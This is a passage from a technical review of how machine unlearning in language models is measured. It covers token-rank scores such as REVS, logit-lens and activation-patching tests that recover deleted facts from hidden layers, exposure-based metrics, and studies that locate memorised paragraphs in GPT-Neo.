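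Ashuach and colleagues tested these choices on e-mail addresses in GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. They gave each variant a combined score out of 100 for hiding the target addresses and preserving others. Selecting neurons by both response and association with the target scored 75.2, against 68.8 for response alone and 22.4 for association alone. Targeting the two most common tokens instead of the rarest lowered the score to 55.6. Setting neurons to zero was much less precise than editing them. Zeroing five neurons left the model unable to produce any of the addresses it was supposed to keep.

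### Is hiding one token enough?

To score the result, Ashuach and colleagues take the rank $r_t$ of each target token and cap it at $k$:

$$\text{Score@}k(t) = \begin{cases} r_t/k & \text{if } r_t < k \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \text{Efficacy@}k = \max_{t \in T}\ \text{Score@}k(t)$$

Here $T$ is the set of target tokens. With $k = 100$, a token in third place scores 0.03 and a token in 250th place scores 1. If a secret's two target tokens have these scores, its efficacy is 1, the highest possible value.

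A token's rank gives only a loose indication of its probability. A token in third place may have a probability of 0.3 or of one in a million. Rank does set an upper limit, so a token in 100th place cannot have a probability above 1%. A token at that limit would still be likely to appear if an attacker drew thousands of samples, though the true probability will usually be much lower. With top-40 sampling, however, rank determines whether a token can appear at all, since only the 40 highest-ranked tokens can be sampled.

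Taking the maximum is the more questionable choice. Ashuach and colleagues argue that an attacker has to recover every token, so the best-hidden one determines how hard the whole string is to extract. This holds for exact reproduction, because a string can never be more probable than its least probable token. But an attacker who has all but one token may not need the model to find the last one. If the missing token is a group of three digits, there are only 1,000 possibilities to try.

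In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a newspaper-style notice that gives an editor's full name and asks readers to get in touch. After editing, Llama 3 8B no longer wrote the editor's exact email address, but it still wrote the first initial, most of the surname and the correct company domain. The paper partly censors the original address, but the visible letters match the initial and the end of the surname. Anyone reading the notice could guess the rest of the address from the editor's name.

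The near-verbatim test of Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, described above, tolerates a few wrong tokens and so would catch many such cases. A tester could also report the minimum over the target tokens, which is 0.03 in the example with ranks 3 and 250, to show whether any of those tokens is still easy to obtain. The maximum may be good enough for a password, but for an address built from someone's name, the minimum is closer to what its owner would want to know.

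### Social security numbers, e-mails and URLs

Ashuach and colleagues looked for real secrets in the 15,000 passages of the Training Data Extraction Challenge. A detection program found 1,631 e-mail addresses, and Llama 3 8B completed 205 of them under greedy decoding. It also completed 203 long URLs, but none of the 357 phone numbers. For numeric secrets, the researchers therefore wrote sentences containing invented US social security numbers and fine-tuned the model to memorise them.

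They compared REVS with six other methods, all aimed at the same two tokens per secret. MEMIT, Max-Entropy and Head-Projection are model-editing methods, which change selected weights to alter a particular association. Constrained fine-tuning is gradient ascent with a limit on how much the weights can change. The table gives Efficacy@100 as a percentage, averaged over six random splits of the data. "Kept" is the share of other memorised secrets that the model could still reproduce exactly.

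| Method | Numbers: efficacy | Numbers: kept | E-mails: efficacy | E-mails: kept | URLs: efficacy | URLs: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 98.88 | 82.17 | 59.65 | 65.70 | 78.22 | 30.94 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 63.88 | 24.33 | 52.98 | 49.25 | 59.13 | 18.63 |
| MEMIT | 30.70 | 22.67 | 63.63 | 24.84 | 34.37 | 11.98 |
| Max-Entropy | 5.17 | 1.40 | 69.75 | 20.22 | 32.88 | 8.06 |
| Head-Projection | 3.08 | 4.17 | 64.33 | 20.43 | 26.32 | 7.30 |
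| NPO | 38.78 | 6.33 | 24.27 | 50.97 | 10.97 | 50.87 |
| RMU | 13.47 | 38.67 | 15.08 | 32.58 | 12.22 | 41.83 |

REVS did best by far on social security numbers. It used one sentence to unlearn each number, and efficacy was still 89.67 on four other sentences that had also led the model to produce the number. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 47.83 to 44.20, which Ashuach and colleagues attribute to the targets being numbers.

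On e-mails, all three older editing methods had higher efficacy than REVS, but they kept only 20% to 25% of the other addresses, against 65.70% for REVS. MEMIT's lead in efficacy is small compared with the variation between splits. REVS has the best combined score on all three kinds of secret, although it destroyed about a third of the e-mail addresses it should have left alone and more than two thirds of the URLs. Its advantage also depends on the model, since on GPT-J Head-Projection kept more of the other addresses than REVS (75.58% against 68.98%) and came close to it on the combined score.

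An average efficacy of 59.65 is hard to interpret. It could mean that the better-hidden token of every address is in about 60th place, or that six addresses in ten have a token outside the top 100 and the other four are untouched. In the second case, people whose addresses were untouched would have much more reason to complain than the others.

The experiment with social security numbers already had a reference model, Llama 3 8B before the fine-tuning that taught it the numbers. A model that has never seen a number should rank the right three-digit group outside the top 100 about nine times in ten, so a model that has forgotten the number should have an efficacy close to 100. For e-mail addresses, however, a model that has never seen the address may still rank parts of a person's name near the top if the prompt contains that name, because many addresses consist of names. Such a model would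 have a low efficacy on these addresses even though it never memorised them.

### When a low score is too low

Like Jang and colleagues' thresholds, neither measure penalises a model for going too far, so a ruined model can get the best score.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OBLIVIATE* (not Russinovich and Salem's method of the same name), apply a version of remnant memorisation accuracy to whole documents. They add up the true tokens' probabilities in each document and average the sums over all documents. The table shows some of their results for the Harry Potter novels. MMLU tests general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

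| Model | Sum of token probabilities per document | MMLU, % | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2,560 | 46.4 | 4.02 |
| NPO | 2,287 | 44.9 | 2.97 |
| Gradient ascent | about $10^{-15}$ | 26.9 | 1.00 |
| OBLIVIATE | 7.45 | 45.6 | 4.11 |

Gradient ascent has the best memorisation score, but the resulting model did barely better than guessing on MMLU. *FAME* (2025), which tests unlearning of facts about invented actors, similarly calls the forgetting achieved by aggressive loss maximisation largely artificial.

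OBLIVIATE keeps the model usable, but its score is also far below a natural level. No token's probability can exceed 1, so a sum of 2,560 means that the documents average at least 2,560 tokens, and a sum of 7.45 means an average probability of less than 0.003 per token. The GPT-Neo and OPT models that Lee and colleagues tested gave the true tokens of unseen text an average probability between 0.31 and 0.50. The models and texts differ, but not by enough to explain a hundredfold gap. OBLIVIATE trains the model to give selected words from the novels zero probability, and someone who knows the novels could notice that those words are missing.

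A very low score also does not mean that the information is unrecoverable. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that direct prompts retrieved 14.5% of the private data from a model before unlearning and 0.49% after NPO. Brief fine-tuning then raised the NPO model's figure to about 57%, nearly as high as the original model's after the same fine-tuning. A retrained model reached only 13%.

### Counting the passages at both extremes

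The forgetting thresholds of Jang and colleagues apply to an average, so a model could meet them and still recite a passage. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) found this in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* when they ran gradient ascent on 32 passages with GPT-Neo 1.3B until average memorisation accuracy met the 33% threshold. Five passages still scored above 60%, and eight had fallen below 10%.

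They therefore propose counting the passages whose memorisation accuracy $g(x)$ lies at either extreme:

$$c(D_f) = \sum_{x \in D_f} \mathbf{1}\{\,g(x) \le 0.15 \ \text{ or }\ g(x) \ge 0.60\,\}$$

$D_f$ is the set of passages to forget. They also changed gradient ascent so that it produces fewer such outliers. In each pass, selective gradient ascent trains only on passages that still score above 70%. When none is left, it trains on whichever passage is most memorised until the average reaches the threshold. The model is therefore not trained further on passages it has already forgotten.

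| GPT-Neo | Outliers among 16 passages before unlearning | After gradient ascent | After selective gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.3B | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.7B | 16.0 | 7.0 | 0.8 |

The figures are averages over five sets of passages. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the selective version also reduced the dialogue score less, from 12.86 to 12.63, compared with 11.34 for the other version. Both versions severely reduced the score on the smallest model.

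Passages below 15% count as failures because an outsider may be able to tell that someone deleted them. To demonstrate this, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou made slightly altered versions of each text by masking some words and letting another model fill the gaps. The original and its variants should be about equally easy to predict for a model that has never seen any of them. The test flags a text if

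$$\Big|\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(\tilde x_i)\,\Big| > \gamma$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\tilde x_i$ are the variants and $\gamma$ is a threshold. A memorised text has a much lower loss than its variants, and an over-suppressed one has a much higher loss. Because the test uses the absolute difference, it catches both.

They ran the test on GPT-Neo 1.3B with 128 Enron e-mails from the training data and 128 chat dialogues from outside it. With no false alarms, the test identified 60% of the e-mails before unlearning and 90% afterwards, so gradient ascent had made it easier to tell that the model had trained on them. The e-mails and dialogues differ in style, which may explain part of the 60% but not the rise.

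The researchers call the over-suppressed passages "extractable", which overstates the danger. An attacker must already have the text to run the test, and learns only that it was in the training data and that someone probably asked for its removal. That can be sensitive, for instance if the text is a medical record, but it is a different harm from leaking the record to someone who has never seen it.

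The two limits are also somewhat arbitrary. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou chose them by experiment and say they depend on the training data. GPT-Neo 1.3B scored 54.2% on average on Lee and colleagues' comparison text, so a score of 60% would not be unusual there. Counting the outliers in a matched set of unseen passages would show how many to expect.

### Relative exposure

*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) compares each deleted text with similar unseen text. It builds on exposure, a 2019 measure of memorisation that ranks a secret among many random strings of the same kind. If the model assigns the secret a higher probability than nearly all of those strings, it has probably memorised the secret.

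Their version replaces the rank with a smoother comparison. Let $\ell_x$ be the loss of a text $x$ under a model $\theta$, and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ the losses of $n$ reference texts under the same model. Then

$$g(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\ell_x}{\ell_x+\ell_1} + \dots + \frac{\ell_x}{\ell_x+\ell_n}\right)$$

(This $g$ is unrelated to Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's.) It is near 0 if $x$ is much easier to predict than the references, 0.5 if the losses are equal, and near 1 if $x$ is much harder. Generalised exposure compares the value under a retrained model with the value under the unlearned one. Relative exposure does without the retrained model. In its place, it uses the original model's average on texts that resemble $x$ but were not in the training data:

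$$\mathrm{RelEx}(x) = \log_2 \overline{g}(\text{similar unseen texts};\,\theta_{\text{original}}) - \log_2 g(x;\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}})$$

Suppose the similar texts have an average $g$ of 0.5 and every reference text has a loss of 90. If the target's loss is 10, then $g = 0.1$ and relative exposure is about 2.3, a sign of memorisation. If unlearning raises the loss to 90, relative exposure is 0. If it raises the loss to 270, then $g = 0.75$ and relative exposure is about −0.6, which Baluta and colleagues call "over-unlearning". The scale is lopsided because $g$ cannot exceed 1, so relative exposure in this example cannot fall below −1, however extreme the suppression.

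They trained T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, to translate between English and German, then tested gradient ascent on it. The forget sets contained either random ten-character strings or ordinary sentence pairs, repeated up to 100 times in training. One pass of gradient ascent over the random strings hardly affected translation, but left them more exposed than unseen strings. On ordinary sentences, exposure fell quickly and translation quality fell with it, because the model also lost similar sentences from its training data. After the full pass, the losses on individual sentences looked nothing like those of a model that had never seen them. They matched better when average exposure first fell below a set threshold, which suggests that stopping early would help.

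Relative exposure closely followed generalised exposure for ordinary sentences, so it may be a workable substitute where retraining takes too much compute. The evidence comes from one small translation model. The tester must also find similar texts that the model has not seen, which is difficult when the training data is secret.

### Two-sided scores and proof of deletion

Recent papers increasingly score both kinds of error. *AI Engram* (2026) measures how far an unlearned model's exact memorisation $E$ is from a retrained model's, in either direction:

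$$\frac{|E_{\text{unlearned}} - E_{\text{retrained}}|}{|E_{\text{original}} - E_{\text{retrained}}|}$$

If the original model scores 0.95 and the retrained one 0.35, an unlearned model that scores 0.05 is as far from the retrained model as one that scores 0.65. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses a privacy score whose sign distinguishes too much suppression from too little. *Forget What Comes Next* avoids the need for a retrained model by comparing exact memorisation with how often the model's predictions would match tokens drawn at random from the forget set. This baseline accounts for common words but not for ordinary language ability, so a model whose score fell to it would probably be over-suppressed.

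A provider may nevertheless want a visible difference, as evidence that it carried out a deletion request. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) study this conflict in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. For each answer, they calculate the average fall in token log-probability from the original model to the unlearned one. If this fall separates deleted answers from retained ones, the provider can show that it treated the deleted data differently. But an outsider, who can query only the deployed model, should not be able to identify the deleted data from its responses.

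On TOFU, eight of eleven methods produced a separation clear enough for the provider, but four of those eight also revealed the deletion to outsiders. NPO and two others passed both tests, so the conflict is avoidable, but all three damaged retained knowledge too much. No method did well on all four of forgetting, retention, secrecy and proof.

Tiwary and colleagues propose to create the gap deliberately and then hide it. Where the gap is too small, extra training pushes the average fall for deleted answers towards 6, roughly a 400-fold drop in a typical token's probability. Users never see the unlearned model's output. The original model drafts each response, and if the unlearned model assigns the draft a much lower probability, a filter rejects it and the original model writes another without the rejected words. With this system, all eleven methods matched a retrained model on both proof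 and secrecy, but the provider has to keep the original model, with the deleted data still in its weights, and use it to write every answer.

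## Reading deleted answers from the middle layers: Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023)

The token ranks and probabilities discussed so far mostly come from a model's last layer. An answer ranked low there may still be easy to read in the middle layers, which is where Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) looked for deleted facts in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*. In one example, they edited a model so that it no longer completed "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" with "Spain". "Spain" was still among the most probable tokens in the middle layers and dropped out only near the last layer.

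A model's output depends directly only on the hidden state after the last layer, so later layers can cancel an answer that earlier ones have already retrieved. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no test of outputs can rule this out. They show that any model's hidden layer can be extended to include every feature of the model before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero so that the outputs stay the same. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly proves that a model can match a retrained model's outputs on all the data and still differ from it internally. Neither proof shows that unlearning methods produce such models. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a more ordinary example, in which deleting an image classifier's output unit for one class stops it from ever naming that class but leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

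### The logit lens

Patil and colleagues read the middle layers with the logit lens, a technique from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It takes the matrix $U$, which normally converts the last hidden state into token scores, and applies it to an earlier state:

$$D^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\phi(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $\phi$ is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. At the last layer, the result is the model's real prediction, and at an earlier layer it is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

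Models do not learn to make their middle layers readable in this way, so the lens can give inaccurate readings. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the tuned lens, a refinement that learns a correction for each layer to bring the reading closer to the model's final prediction.

### A limited list of candidates

Patil and colleagues count a fact as deleted only if the answer is missing from a list of $B$ candidates that an examiner can draw up from the model. If $C_i$ is the list for fact $i$ and $y_i$ the true answer, the share of $N$ facts recovered is

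$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,]$$

Patil, Hase and Bansal allow more than one candidate because even a short list can do harm. Someone could try every entry as a password, or harass a person at every e-mail address on the list. A person who asked for their work address to be deleted might also object if the model reliably produced it among 20 others.

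The result depends on the length of the list. In the main experiment, the best test found 18% of the deleted answers with one candidate and 38% with 20. Longer lists added little. The length must be limited because a list containing GPT-J's entire vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens, would include every one-token answer.

Twenty tokens picked at random from that vocabulary would include the answer about once in 2,500 times, so chance cannot explain the 38%, but informed guessing might explain part of it. A model that had never read about the Autonomous University of Madrid would probably still put Spain on a list of 20, because the prompt contains the word "Madrid". The study had no control model without the facts, so we can't tell how much of the 38% comes from information the edit left behind and how much from guessing. The criterion works better for a random phone number, which no model could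 get in 20 guesses.

### Three ways to fill the list

Two of the tests are white-box, which means they need access to the model's weights and hidden states. One uses the logit lens to collect the most probable tokens from several layers, for example four from each of five layers. The other collects the tokens whose probability changes most between consecutive layers, because the probability of a deleted answer often rises and then falls.

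The third test uses only the model's answers. A separate model rewords the question in four ways, and the examiner samples five answers to each version. This is close to leak@k with yes-or-no grades, except that the question's wording also varies.

The main experiments used GPT-J, with further tests on Llama 2 7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL. The facts came from CounterFact, a set of factual statements to complete, and zsRE, a set of short questions based on Wikipedia. Patil and colleagues kept only facts that the model already knew and that had one-token answers, which left 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE for GPT-J. They deleted each fact separately with one of two editing methods. ROME changes one weight matrix in a single layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several layers.

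The standard edit trained the model to reply "dummy" instead of the answer. With ROME on CounterFact, the usual score for edit success was above 99%, and accuracy on other randomly chosen facts fell by about half a percentage point. Yet the white-box tests recovered up to 38% of the deleted answers, and the reworded questions recovered 29%. With MEMIT on zsRE, the logit lens recovered 89%.

### Which defences helped

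Patil and colleagues then changed the training objective of the edit. The table shows the percentage of answers recovered from GPT-J with 20 candidates after ROME edits on CounterFact. The last column shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on related facts with the same answer.

| Objective of the edit | Top tokens in middle layers | Largest changes between layers | Reworded questions | Loss on related facts |
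|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| Make the answer improbable | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| Give a false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Head-Projection: keep the answer out of the middle layers' top tokens | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 6.4 |
| Max-Entropy: make the middle layers' predictions as uncertain as possible | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| Also make the answer improbable for reworded questions | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |

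Teaching the model a false answer left the true answer readable in nearly every case, even though the deletion looked completely successful from the output. Head-Projection protected well against the white-box test it was designed for, but much less well against the other one. Max-Entropy protected against both. Neither method helped much against reworded questions.

Training on reworded questions also failed to help unless the examiner used exactly the same rewordings. Stronger edits lowered the recovery rate but reduced accuracy on related facts by 27.8 percentage points.

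Max-Entropy's success also depends on the model and the editing method. With MEMIT in place of ROME, the second white-box test still recovered 39% of the CounterFact answers. On GPT2-XL with ROME, the same test recovered 41%, as it did when the edit only made the answer improbable in the output. On Llama 2, Max-Entropy kept both white-box tests below 5%, but reworded questions recovered 53%. The 2023 preprint of *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* warns that defences may always be catching up with new attacks.

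### From one word to a memorised passage

A list of candidate answers is easy to draw up when each answer is one token. For a memorised passage, a tester could give the model the true text up to each position, apply the logit lens and check whether the next true token is among the top 20. This works only for someone who has the text, such as the book's publisher, because an attacker without it would face about $10^{65}$ possible passages, given 20 candidates at each of 50 positions. If the list instead holds 20 complete passages, the test amounts to sampling from the model repeatedly.

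The missing control is also a more serious problem when the deleted text is a passage. Because models can guess much of any text, a top-20 list would include many of the passage's tokens even if the model had not memorised them. Patil and colleagues' 38% therefore cannot be used to estimate how much of a deleted paragraph could be read from the middle layers. Those layers are still worth checking, because an edit can change a model's output while the answer remains readable in earlier layers.

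### REVS and the weakest layer

Ashuach and colleagues applied these tests to secrets several tokens long, such as e-mail addresses, and made them stricter. Patil and colleagues read a selected group of layers, and their defences covered all of that group. Ashuach and colleagues read every layer and count the one that hides the secret worst. With $T$ the set of target tokens, as before, their resistance score is the lowest efficacy in any layer:

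$$\text{Resistance@}k = \min_{\ell}\ \max_{t\in T}\ \text{Score@}k(t,\ell)$$

Suppose that in one layer the two target tokens of an address have ranks 3 and 40, with $k = 100$. Their scores are 0.03 and 0.40, so efficacy in that layer is 0.40. Resistance cannot exceed 0.40, even if both tokens are outside the top 100 in every other layer. The layer with the lowest efficacy therefore limits resistance, but the measure is still lenient about tokens because it ignores the one ranked third.

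They ran three versions of the test: the logit lens, the changes between layers, and the logit lens after inserting random characters into the prompt. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three scores for Llama 3 8B as a percentage, where higher is better.

| Method | Social security numbers | E-mails | URLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 99.3 | 72.0 | 82.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 82.8 | 64.8 | 56.7 |
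| MEMIT | 55.2 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Max-Entropy | 13.6 | 72.8 | 44.9 |
| Head-Projection | 8.6 | 70.3 | 37.8 |
| NPO | 61.6 | 42.1 | 16.8 |
| RMU | 29.5 | 29.8 | 16.9 |

REVS scores highest on numbers and URLs and just below Max-Entropy on e-mails. The combined score is inflated, however, because one of its component tests detects almost nothing. That test, which is based on changes between layers, gives the unedited model a resistance of 91% to 97%, even though the model reproduces all the secrets.

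On Llama 3, REVS scored exactly the same on the logit-lens test as on the final output for all three kinds of secret, so reading the middle layers revealed nothing extra. On GPT-J, reading them did reveal more, and REVS's score for e-mails fell from 97.22 at the output to 81.05 at the weakest layer, while MEMIT's fell from 88.23 to 79.62. The Llama result could mean that the middle layers held nothing more, or that the logit lens could not detect what they held.

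Another problem was that RMU and NPO made URLs easier to extract when the prompt contained random characters, although they made extraction harder with the original prompt. The unedited model's resistance to the random-character test was 36% on URLs, compared with about 14% after either method.

### Letting another model read the hidden state

A tester can avoid the logit lens's fixed matrix by passing the hidden state to a working model and checking what that model can produce from it. Huang, Yang and Potts used this method, called activation patching, when they swapped hidden states between runs. In their 2026 comparison of 20 scores, Lee and colleagues use patching to measure what they call the depth of unlearning.

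Their method needs the original model, the retrained reference model and the unlearned model. All three process the same question and true answer. The score then takes two stages:

1. At one layer, replace the original model's hidden states at the positions that predict the answer with those of the retrained model. Record how far the average log-probability of the answer's tokens falls, and call this $\Delta_1$. Repeat for every layer, and keep those where the fall exceeds 0.05.
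2. Do the same with the unlearned model's states to get $\Delta_2$. If unlearning removed the information, $\Delta_2$ should be about as large as $\Delta_1$. If the information is intact, the original model can still use it and $\Delta_2$ is close to zero.

The depth score is the average of the ratio $\Delta_2/\Delta_1$, limited to values between 0 and 1, with more weight on layers where $\Delta_1$ is large:

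$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_{1,\ell}\cdot \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_{2,\ell}/\Delta_{1,\ell},\,0,\,1)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_{1,\ell}}$$

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model trained to prefer "I don't know" had forgotten one TOFU answer, "historical fiction". At layer 13, patching the retrained model's hidden states into the original model lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while patching in the unlearned model's states lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The logit lens gave a ratio of 1 at the same layer, meaning complete erasure. Over all layers, measured erasure was 0.801 with the lens and 0.209 with patching. The researchers think unlearning had distorted the hidden states in a way that the lens's fixed matrix could not decode but the original model's remaining layers could.

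### How often do the scores disagree?

Lee and colleagues' comparisons give some idea of how often internal and output scores disagree, though they do not count the disagreements across their 150 unlearned models. They ranked eight unlearning methods by a combination of memorisation, privacy and usefulness, then added the depth score to the privacy part. Only NPO and a variant called SimNPO changed places. NPO had the higher output-based privacy score (0.875 against 0.816) but the lower depth score (0.619 against 0.739).

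Individual methods can show much larger gaps. Dong and colleagues' UNDIAL scored 0.091 on output-based privacy and 0.871 on depth, so a method can erase answers inside the model and still score poorly on output-based privacy. The gap also depends on the kind of question. In one model trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no answers had an average depth of 0.624, while names, titles and other answers all averaged below 0.05.

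Internal measures are not always more accurate than measures of a model's output. The depth score separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not with an accuracy of 0.971 (where 0.5 is chance), and the logit lens with 0.927. The best output score reached 0.947, and two other internal measures reached only 0.648 and 0.712. The depth score's larger advantage was its stability when the researchers compressed or briefly retrained the models.

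When no retrained model is available, the second stage alone ranks the 150 models almost identically to the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Used alone, the second stage has no natural scale, so it can compare methods but not show that any of them has erased enough. The full score cannot detect excessive suppression either, because it is capped at 1. Lee and colleagues leave its use on long text an open question.

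### Does the model use what a tester can read?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's success shows that the information is in those states, but not that the model uses it. A probe can even succeed on the states of a model with random weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to form hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening in the model. The logit lens has no classifier to train, so it cannot learn the answers itself, but it too may reveal information that the model does not use.

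Patching addresses part of the objection by showing that a model can turn the state into the answer. But Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TULIP* that if the receiving model has already learned the fact, its later layers may supply the answer themselves. The receiving model in Lee and colleagues' test has learned the facts, but their first stage reduces the problem by measuring how well that model answers when given states from a model that never learned them.

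Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by patching in the opposite direction. They moved single hidden states from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned TOFU's facts into one trained without the facts about 5% of the authors. Without patching, the second model predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers, given the true text before each one. It predicted all of them when it received a state from the first model. Success at the last layer is almost guaranteed because hardly any computation remains, but the transfer also worked from middle layers. The depth at which it worked varied widely from token to token, and the logit lens located it better than the tuned lens. Kim and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens's extra training lets it predict a token before the model's own computation has determined it.

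*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests more directly whether a model uses information in its hidden states, by removing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. This suits a model that still gives the answer, but an unlearned model has already stopped giving it, so the test may find no change even when the answer is fully recoverable.

The objection matters less for privacy than for the claim that an unlearning method failed. An attacker who finds an address on a list of 20 has the address, whether or not the model was using it. But a retrained model may also contain readable traces of a fact it can infer, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare each layer with several retrained models. A probe score above the retrained models' range suggests that data is still hidden in the model, and a score below it suggests that the method removed too much.

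They also show that unused information can quickly become useful again. Their image classifiers contained a backdoor, a pattern that makes the classifier give a label chosen by an attacker. Editing one layer reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but probes still found the pattern in earlier layers. One to ten training steps restored the backdoor. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images was enough, while the same step had almost no effect on a classifier that had never had the backdoor.

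## Finding a memorised paragraph in GPT-Neo: Stoehr and colleagues (2024)

Hidden states last only while a model is processing a text, so the most direct way to check whether a passage has been deleted would be to examine the weights that store it. This is possible only if the model stores the passage in particular weights and researchers can find them.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tried to locate memorised paragraphs in the weights of GPT-Neo 125M, the small model that Huang, Yang and Potts used for their unlearning tests. Stoehr and colleagues adapted part of their method from an earlier study of image classifiers.

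### Mislabelled images and a handful of neurons

Several researchers had argued that the early layers of a neural network learn general features while the last few memorise the exceptions. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested this by giving 10% of the training images a random wrong label. If a picture of a frog is labelled "truck", a network can learn that label only by memorising the picture, so the mislabelled images served as memorised examples and the rest as a comparison.

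They first examined gradients. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and training uses it to adjust the weight. The mislabelled tenth of the images contributed about as much to the gradients as the other nine tenths combined, but no single layer stood out.

Next they took a finished network and returned one layer at a time to an earlier checkpoint. Rewinding the last layers had little effect on the memorised images, even when the checkpoint came from before the network had learned most of the false labels. Some other layers mattered more, but these differed between network designs and also mattered for correctly labelled images. They also reset one layer completely and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, keeping the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled images their false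 labels, although these images were not used in the retraining. The other layers must already have held enough information to do this.

Finally, they switched off the most influential neurons one by one until the network changed its answer for a given image. In most layers of these networks, a "neuron" means a whole channel, the output of one filter across the image. The answer changed after an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were spread over many layers. Maini and colleagues conclude that memorisation is confined to a few neurons, but not to a few layers.

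The number may also be small because a memorised label has less support than a label that follows from everything else the network has learned, so less damage overturns it. Switching one label out of ten is also a much smaller change than disrupting 50 tokens of text.

Maini and colleagues also showed that a developer can choose in advance which neurons store memorised examples. During training, they kept some neurons always on and assigned each image a few others that were active only for that image. Switching off the image-specific neurons after training cut accuracy on the false labels from 99.3% to 3.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. GPT-Neo was not trained this way, so its memorised text could be anywhere in its weights.

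### Comparing gradients for 442 paragraphs

Stoehr and colleagues started with 13,450 paragraphs from the Pile, each 100 tokens long. They had already removed paragraphs with many repeated tokens and those containing words such as "license" and "copyright", which are common in the Pile's stock text. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and counted how many of the next 50 it got right under greedy decoding before its first mistake. The 442 paragraphs with a perfect score of 50 formed the memorised group, and the 12,422 with a score of 10 or less formed the comparison group. They left out the few hundred in between. Despite the filtering, the memorised examples they print are mostly stock text: newsletter sign-up forms, a baseball trademark notice and web-page code.

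Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which work side by side to move information between tokens. A head has four weight matrices. Its query and key matrices determine how much attention each token pays to earlier ones, and its value and output matrices determine what information passes along. With the two matrices of the feed-forward layer, this makes 50 components per layer. For each component $c$ in layer $l$, the researchers took the largest absolute gradient of any weight in it:

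$$\Delta\theta_{l,c} = \max_{d}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the last 50 tokens. They averaged the results over 50 memorised paragraphs and, separately, over 50 others.

Gradients were smaller overall for memorised paragraphs, as expected for text the model already predicts well. A larger share of the gradient was also in the lower layers, and a smaller share in the upper ones. Partly memorised paragraphs fell in between, and the pattern shifted smoothly as the number of correct tokens rose.

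The memorised paragraphs are also much easier to predict than the non-memorised ones, and the study has no group of equally predictable text that the model had never seen. Some of the shift towards lower layers could therefore be due to predictability rather than memorisation.

### A head that attends to rare tokens

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the third head in the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) stood out from the other components. To see what the head does, Stoehr and colleagues measured how strongly it attends to each token of the prefix when the model is about to write the first new token. In the newsletter text, it attended to words such as "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words.

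They then ranked the tokens in every paragraph from rarest to most frequent and added up each head's attention by rank. For head 2, attention and frequency correlated at −0.97. The researchers suggest that the model may combine a paragraph's rare words into a kind of signature and use it to look up the paragraph in its memory.

The correlation is less striking than it looks because it compares totals for each rank, and summing across thousands of paragraphs removes most of the variation between individual tokens. The calculation also covered every paragraph in the collection, memorised or not. A head that picks out rare words in any text probably performs a generally useful function that recitation also depends on.

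### Changing one token of the prefix

If the model identifies a paragraph by its distinctive words, changing one of them should disrupt the recitation. Stoehr and colleagues replaced each token of the prefix in turn with a random one. In the newsletter text, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, reduced the exact match from 50 tokens to five.

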